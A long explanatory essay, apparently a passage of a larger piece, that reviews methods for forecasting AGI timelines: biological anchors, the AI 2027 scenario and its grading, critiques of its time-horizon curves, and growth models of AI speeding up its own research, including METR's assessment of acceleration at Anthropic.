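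Another explanation for the late date is that a forecast of AI in the 2030s would have seemed less respectable in 2020. A reader argues this in the discussion of Alexander's reassessment, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* (2026), and suggests that Cotra might have adjusted other inputs if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had little room for adjustment, because she had only one suitable study of algorithms and had got nearly everything else right. But in 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, mostly, she said, after more thought and conversation, not because of events. The reader noted that this update made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. So she did have room to choose, though that is not evidence that social pressure influenced her.

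### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), through an invented dialogue, that the method was unsound whatever numbers went into it. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph. The second is how fast knowledge of AI improves, which is much harder to plot. The third is how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge, about which he thinks people know almost nothing.

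Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain at 10^13 operations a second. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2010, but strong AI had not arrived. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra included. Yudkowsky thinks a deeper problem remains, because engineers and nature use computation in completely different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, and he sees no better reason to expect it when they match the brain's operations per second.

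Alexander illustrates the objection with an imaginary Victorian who knows that the Moon travels through space and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year when ocean liners are as big as the Moon. Alexander fudges the numbers slightly to get a predicted date of 2052.

Cotra's report, as Alexander summarises it, contains a partial answer. Computation and knowledge can substitute for each other, because someone with unlimited computing power and no ideas could in principle rerun evolution until it produced intelligence. Knowledge then consists of finding ways to do what is already possible with less computation, and the model counts that as algorithmic progress. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation that commissioned the report, replied to the comparison with electricity. He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power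 and its abilities had begun to resemble those of animals that use similar amounts. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions.

Replying in 2022, Alexander said he was persuaded that human designs usually fall short of nature's by a limited factor, and that researchers tend to find suitable methods once they have enough computing power. But he said only that the report should change his mind by more than zero.

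Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms improve. It implied that researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, which he considered plainly false. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, had relevant data on chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but the old programs could not practically have reached the strength of 2015 programs, however much computing power they had. Algorithmic progress therefore looks modest when researchers measure it against an old target, as Cotra's main source did, and enormous when they measure it against a recent one.

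Later events support parts of both positions. In about 2023, developers passed 10^24 training operations, the simple count for a human lifetime, and the resulting systems did not match people. Moravec's forecast had failed in the same way. Cotra, however, had already judged the lifetime count too low. Her largest error was about the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said was hard to graph. Yet researchers can now measure that growth well enough to include it in a model.

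Yudkowsky also thought a new approach would probably overtake the one Cotra was projecting. Alexander sees no such shift so far and regards the reasoning models of 2024 as too small a change to count. But their success does expose a gap in Cotra's model, which counted only the computing power used in training, because reasoning models use more of it while answering.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He expected AI sooner because he thought either current methods would succeed quickly or people would have decades to find better ones. But he chose not to publish a full forecast. He acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, and he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. That is too little to compare his accuracy with hers in detail.

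### The brain or the present?

The trend lines in the previous section start from what AI can do now. Cotra's method extends trends in computing power and algorithms, and takes its end point from biology. Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025) compares the two approaches. He thinks extrapolating from current abilities is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do a little. For tasks that it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the brain, the available data and the difficulty of the task.

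His examples are forecasts that assumed future AI would resemble the AI of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on programmers writing rules for every contingency. Systems that learned from examples soon proved this wrong. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Even accurate forecasts of progress on the abilities in that table would have missed the main abilities of AI in 2025.

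Unlike Cotra, Erdil treats the brain as proof that certain resources are enough. This avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection, since engineers may need fewer resources than the brain did. Developers can already match the brain's estimated computing speed, the 10^24 operations it performs in a lifetime and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person sees. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. A search like evolution should find one with fewer than 10^45 operations, a bound Erdil takes from the physical limits on how much computation evolution could have done.

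Erdil guesses that AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total, and that this will grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the search for human-level AI is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude between the current total and 10^45, the next three orders of magnitude give a chance of 3 in 19 to 3 in 15, or 16% to 20%. Erdil takes 20% and halves it in case his model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

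The calculation assumes that success is equally likely at every scale, and Erdil's only basis for that is that the answer is unknown. Forecasters who extrapolate trends can at least correct their predictions regularly against new measurements, as Cotra had to do within weeks when METR measured Opus 4.6. Nobody has a comparable way to check how much of the search for a brain-like algorithm remains.

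Crox's second change to Davidson's model combines the two approaches. He set aside the brain-based requirement and estimated that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI researchers' work, within a range of 1% to 10%. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% would take about a million times more effective compute. He admits that he has little evidence for the starting figure. When he varied it together with the growth rate and the size of the remaining gap, his date for full automation ranged from the end of 2026 to the mid-2030s.

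## What has the AI 2027 scenario shown about detailed forecasts?

A scenario describes the years before human-level AI one at a time, so readers can start checking it within months, whereas a computing-power model gives only a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has written two scenarios. The first, from 2021, covers the years up to 2026, so readers can now check almost all of it.

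### A 2021 essay about 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and so on to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. In places he kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

In 2026 he went through the essay with Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk*. The table draws on their conversation, published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

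| Year in the essay | What the essay described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn back their training costs within a year or so | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion, well above what it cost to train a model |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
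| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads until rival political camps use separate internets | Nothing on this scale has been visible |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as experts | A system called Cicero played about that well in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers let models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models became the main source of progress |
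| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work after training on games | The assistants arrived, but after training on coding, mathematics and web research |

Kokotajlo was most accurate about the order of technical steps. He worked out what developers would probably try next once they had a model that predicted text, which led him to describe chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and teams of AI agents. He says he was lucky to get the years nearly right.

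His largest errors were about how people and industries would respond. He assumed that technology companies would keep moderating their sites in ways that favoured the left, and that their opponents would build separate platforms. Many companies instead cut back on moderation. The essay also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election.

The essay's success is hard to measure. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and Kokotajlo says his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge properly. People also went back to this essay because it had held up, while most forecasts from 2021 were not reviewed. A long story will probably contain mistakes. If it has 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all are right is only 12%.

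### How the authors built *AI 2027*

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the arrival of superintelligence in *AI 2027*. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded that draft and started again. In the first ending, a race between companies and countries leads to an AI takeover. They later added a second ending, in which people slow down and keep control. Lifland, one of the five authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose what seemed most likely and then filled in details that were each unlikely.

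The first set of calculations behind the story's dates estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One method extended METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months, until it reached the length of task a superhuman coder should manage. The other method, which the authors preferred, estimated when AI would master a research-engineering benchmark, then added time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. Both methods moved the date earlier to account for AI's growing help with research.

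A second model, the takeoff model, estimated the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. According to Scott Alexander's explanation, which appears in a wiki entry titled *AI 2027*, about half of AI progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power grew as before, overall progress would be about five times as fast. In the scenario, this speedup takes AI from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027.

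### Why the scenario was faster than its authors expected

None of the authors thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. When they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Their mode, the single most likely year, was 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

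Choosing the most likely next step each time produces early dates because delays can be much longer than time savings. Suppose a project has four stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking a year. The most likely path, three months at every stage, takes 12 months, but it has only a 6% chance of happening. The project has only an even chance of finishing within 21 months.

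Many readers took the scenario's dates as its authors' best guess. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the articles had compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model that used Lifland's assumptions rather than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by less than the articles implied. The authors admit that they hadn't displayed their original medians prominently, and the scenario's title probably added to the confusion.

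### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's numbers with events. It gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, reaching that value in October. By this measure, reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

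The scenario did better on OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. It also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Whether the time horizon grew as fast as predicted depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's measurements rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their original graph, which contained an error.

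Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, overall, progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. They based this figure on averages over categories of prediction, which ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median individual prediction gave 84%. The results can differ because categories hold different numbers of predictions. For example, if one category holds six predictions with a pace of 0.9, and two others hold one prediction each with a pace of 0.3, the average over predictions is 0.75 but the average over categories is 0.5. They preferred the category average, but neither method is clearly correct, because there is no settled rule for how much a valuation should count relative to a test score.

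The 65% average mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and it hid a large failure on software research. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of this research was, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. The research figure was also low partly because the project had reduced its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

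In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate to about 75%, based on newer data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of this rise came from no longer grading the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench forecast, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025.

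At 75% of the predicted pace, the world in August 2026 was about four months behind the AI 2027 scenario, which had been published 16 months earlier. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 28 months, until mid-2027, and at 65% it would take 32 months, until late 2027.

The written story also had mixed results. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late, although these were the easiest to get right. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the early 2026 chapter, about coding automation, was very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects and the leading American company secures itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. According to the same update, neither had happened,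 although the scenario was close on how far Chinese models trailed American ones.

AI progress on real work may be falling further behind the scenario. Naam compares the scenario's curve with OpenAI's data on tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on those tasks grew much more slowly than the scenario projected. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

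These grades also provide little evidence about superintelligence, the most dramatic part of the scenario. Most of the predictions graded so far extend trends that were already visible when AI 2027 was written. The claim about superintelligence depends on the scenario's takeoff model, which only events in 2027 or later can test.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors have forecast dates for several milestones, and articles about the forecasts often treat those dates as interchangeable. An *automated coder* is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *superhuman coder* in the original model is slightly more capable than an automated coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors define *AGI* as an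 AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

The table gives their stated medians. The AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, and the first dates for an automated coder come from its posts of early 2026. The spring revision comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

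| Milestone | When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated coder | Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Before November 2026 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
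| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI 2027's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the November revision followed a METR study that found progress at Anthropic running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The authors also gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their new dates assume that no one deliberately slows AI development by much.

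### A test of revisions

Forecasters can learn something from these revisions without waiting for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and is sure that next month's news will raise this to 40%. She then already has reason to say 40%. If a forecast uses all the available information, the average of the values it might take next month must equal its value today:

probability today = average of possible probabilities next month

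Someone with the same information should therefore expect the forecast to change by zero on average, but upward and downward revisions needn't be equally likely. A forecaster who now says 30% might see an 80% chance of a quiet year that lowers her forecast to 20%, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough that raises it to 70%. These average 30%, her current forecast, even though her next revision will probably be downward.

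The rule applies to probabilities, but only roughly to median dates. Median dates, like Metaculus's, tend to move later as time passes without AGI. This tendency could explain about nine months of the change in Kokotajlo's median between April 2025 and January 2026, but the median moved by about two and a half years, so most of the change needs another explanation.

Over a longer period, the revisions look predictable, because each usually went in the same direction as the one before. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then moved later twice. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times between 2018 and the end of 2022, from about 2070 to 2027, then moved later four times. This suggests that both men reacted too little to each piece of news and had to revise again. Lifland partly supports this reading. He says his January 2024 change may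 have come from further digesting a revision by Cotra.

But this is a small sample from two people who work together, and some revisions may be successive responses to the same news. The stated dates are also imprecise. A forecaster commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said their own views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the comparison after checking the numbers and added that their own views were not very stable.

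The forecast's clearest failure came in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. The change came mainly from better modelling of how AI would automate research and had little to do with events, so the forecasters could have done much of the reasoning behind it in April. That work takes time, and they were right to correct the model, but the size of the correction shows how uncertain the original dates were.

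In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes a similar complaint about the November revision, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, so people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. The AI 2027 forecasters, however, say that the METR study surprised them. They think it implies that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that at less than 4%. Either something unlikely happened, the study's estimate is too high, or the model's forecast was overconfident.

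Large swings alone do not show that a forecaster is careless. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts with a probability p, the squares of the later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is resolved. For a forecast that starts at 40%, that average is 0.24. If the forecast falls to 20% and then rises to 50%, the squares add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. From 50%, the squares of the remaining changes should add another 0.25 on average, so the total is likely to exceed 0.24. One question can go over by chance, but a forecaster whose totals are too large on many questions is overreacting to news.

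Keeping a forecast steady is no better evidence of skill, since a forecaster who ignores all news never revises anything. Agreement between forecasters can also mislead. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described a move to later dates, and *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described a move back towards faster progress. The later post identifies a specific error. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. Kokotajlo, however, had set his August 2025 date after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, so the two groups' similar revisions are not independent evidence.

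### Did the authors estimate their curves or choose them?

The most detailed criticism of the original model came in 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The review covers only the forecast of superhuman coders, and it mainly criticizes the curve used for the time horizon. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady exponential growth and roughly 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

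If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into a finite time:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / 0.1 = 10T

If T is 4.5 months and the curve starts in early 2025, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in about the last quarter of 2028. The table shows how far this curve departs from steady doubling, without counting any speedup from AI's help with research.

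| Time since early 2025 | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |
| 3 years 9 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

One curve in the AI 2027 timelines forecast assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on its starting value, so the curve can predict superhuman coders within four years however weak AI is today. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The original code also treated the 10% figure as certain, despite its large effect on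 the result.

AI 2027 gave several reasons for the curve. One was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts that this applies to AI, because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. Another reason was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. A third reason was the recent speed-up in METR's data, but that could equally reflect a one-time gain or a switch to a faster steady pace.

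Other numbers were also matters of judgement. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, thought six weeks would be enough. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, this disagreement alone moves the date by about 28 months. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

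Lifland checked titotal's review for factual errors, accepted some of the criticism and released an updated model, but he disagreed about method. The authors defended the model as the least bad one and said that publishing it let others examine and criticize their reasoning. Zvi thought the dispute was mostly about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked for too much. Another reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, praised the review but argued that a flawed model can still be useful. Its writer had earlier run the program with the probability of the superexponential curve set to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

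By August 2026 the AI 2027 team had acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, because no one knew which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the amount above 1x doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require 20x. On these estimates, the amount above 1x would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

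This method has a clearer end point, but it still depends on judgement. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR warned was probably too low. If uplift was really 1.2x in August 2026 and nothing else changed, the date would be about a year later. Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all of them, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

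The critics were right that the original dates were poorly supported, but such forecasts can be too late as well as too early. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that the median he gave in 2025 for a superhuman coder, 2030, now looked better than the original model's December 2028. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

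## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up its own development?

The AI 2027 team moved its forecast dates earlier in November 2026 because AI seemed to be speeding up AI research. This feedback loop makes forecasting harder because people who extend a trend line assume that the causes of past progress will keep growing as they did. If AI is one of those causes, progress can speed up without any change in spending or hiring, or it can slow down once the easy gains are gone. Which happens depends on a few quantities that outsiders can barely measure.

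### A growth model with a feedback loop

Economists often start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, it tracks the level of software, A, which is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the developer can train an equally capable system with half the computation. The equation is

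growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort produces about 1.5 times the progress, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 30% unless effort increases.

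While people do all the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI systems can do it, R grows with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest version, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

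The table uses λ = 0.6 and follows 20 doublings, which would improve software about a millionfold.

| β | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 20 doublings, compared with the first | Total if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% less | 11 times as long | 5.6 years |
| 0.6 | The same | 20 times as long | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 11% more | 64 times as long | 32 years |

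After the first doubling, the growth rates in the top and bottom rows differ by less than a fifth. A forecaster with a year or two of noisy measurements could easily fail to tell them apart, even though one leads to a millionfold improvement in under six years and the other takes a generation to reach it.

In the top row, as on the superexponential curve behind *AI 2027*, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Here that time is about 15 times the length of the first doubling. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail at some point. It also leaves out everything except software, such as the supply of chips.

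### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a realistic model has to include how much it helps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into links. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. They measure each link by how many percent one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, and multiply the results:

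strength of the loop = (λ ÷ β) × (response of research effort to AI's abilities) × (response of AI's abilities to software)

If the strength is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no people or chips. In the simple model, the last two responses multiply to 1, so the strength depends only on λ and β.

In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. Even with AI doing all the research, progress could keep slowing if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if chips or data ran short. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research is therefore not enough to predict how fast AI will improve afterward.

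The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research, the percentage by which software eventually improves if effort rises permanently by 1%. Researchers can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately, because when growth is steady, it equals the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of effort.

Published figures for both rates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that software improves by a factor of 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. For effort, they cite annual growth of two to three times in staff at leading companies and about 3.3 times in chips. If salaries make up about a third of the cost, as one study they cite found for training models, effort grows roughly threefold a year. The table shows what each software estimate would then imply. Its last column assumes that AI does all the research and that λ is 0.6.

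| Yearly improvement in software | Return to research | Time for 20 doublings, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 49 times as long |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 20 times as long |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 times as long |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 5 times as long |

The estimates of 2.5 and 3 cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so some of the spread comes from measuring different things. But the estimates of 3.5 and 10 both cover the whole development process. Two forecasters using the same equation with different published figures could reach opposite conclusions, one predicting runaway progress and the other a gradual slowdown.

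The estimate of effort is no more reliable. Companies publish how many people they employ, but not how many are researchers. There are no public data on how much computing power they use to run AI systems for research, the input that matters most if AI is taking over the work.

For the other two links, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. They found that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since companies released coding agents, reported gains among AI engineers have suggested about 9% per point. In September 2026 they concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but that it had been getting stronger and might become self-sustaining in the near future.

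A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Nine is 60% of 15, so the strength of the loop is about 0.6. A 1% improvement in software then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If the numbers of people and chips keep growing as before, software progress would eventually settle at about 2.5 times the pace it would have had without the feedback loop, rather than accelerating forever. So AI can double a company's pace of progress even if the loop is not self-sustaining.

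The 9% figure depends on how much AI helps researchers, and estimates of this differ even more than estimates of software progress. Suppose AI's help grew from nothing to its current level while the index rose by 15 points, about a year of progress at the index's earlier pace. If AI now doubles research productivity, the gain is about 5% per point. If it quadruples productivity, as Anthropic's staff estimated in an earlier survey, the gain is about 10%. If it multiplies productivity by 12, as they reported in October, the gain is about 18%, and the loop is already self-sustaining.

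Researchers have tried not to rely on such self-reports. Anthropic announced that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new lines of code were as good and as concise as the old ones, and he notes that others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts even these figures, because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities.

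AI may also help with only part of the research, which would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of model. A forecaster who extended the trend from the middle of such a speedup would predict far too much progress.

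### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods, computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was helping. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

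Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index. METR found that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

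METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI. If the extra pace is 0.9 times the old rate, AI added about 0.7, which would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate from AI alone. The AI Futures Project took this figure from the study as a minimum. Staff told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

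An acceleration this large is surprising under the growth model. About half of AI progress since 2020 came from algorithms and the rest from computing power, according to the estimate behind *AI 2027*. If the part due to computing power kept its old pace, software must have improved 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. With λ = 0.6, that would take between five and six times the research effort needed to keep software on its old trend. METR similarly says that, because of diminishing returns, a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in other inputs.

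METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. It found no evidence that the next 12 months would bring a significant shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas, or computing power for training or experiments. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. They did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development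 amid slowdown calls* that some of the METR team disagreed with one another.

### Was the old pace unusually slow?

An estimate of acceleration divides a recent growth rate by an earlier one, so it can be high because the recent rate is fast or because the earlier one was slow. METR lists Anthropic's unusually low growth rate in 2023 to 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, much of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. For example, if the earlier growth rate was really about a third faster, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

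The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Across the alternatives METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with most of the earlier speed-up, may account for part of the change. METR's baseline period includes the months before reasoning models appeared and the months when companies were learning to train them. Comparing later progress with that period could make gains from a better training method look like gains from AI assistants. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since then.

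Progress could also speed up without AI doing any research, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and staff. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is obviously already operating in individual companies.

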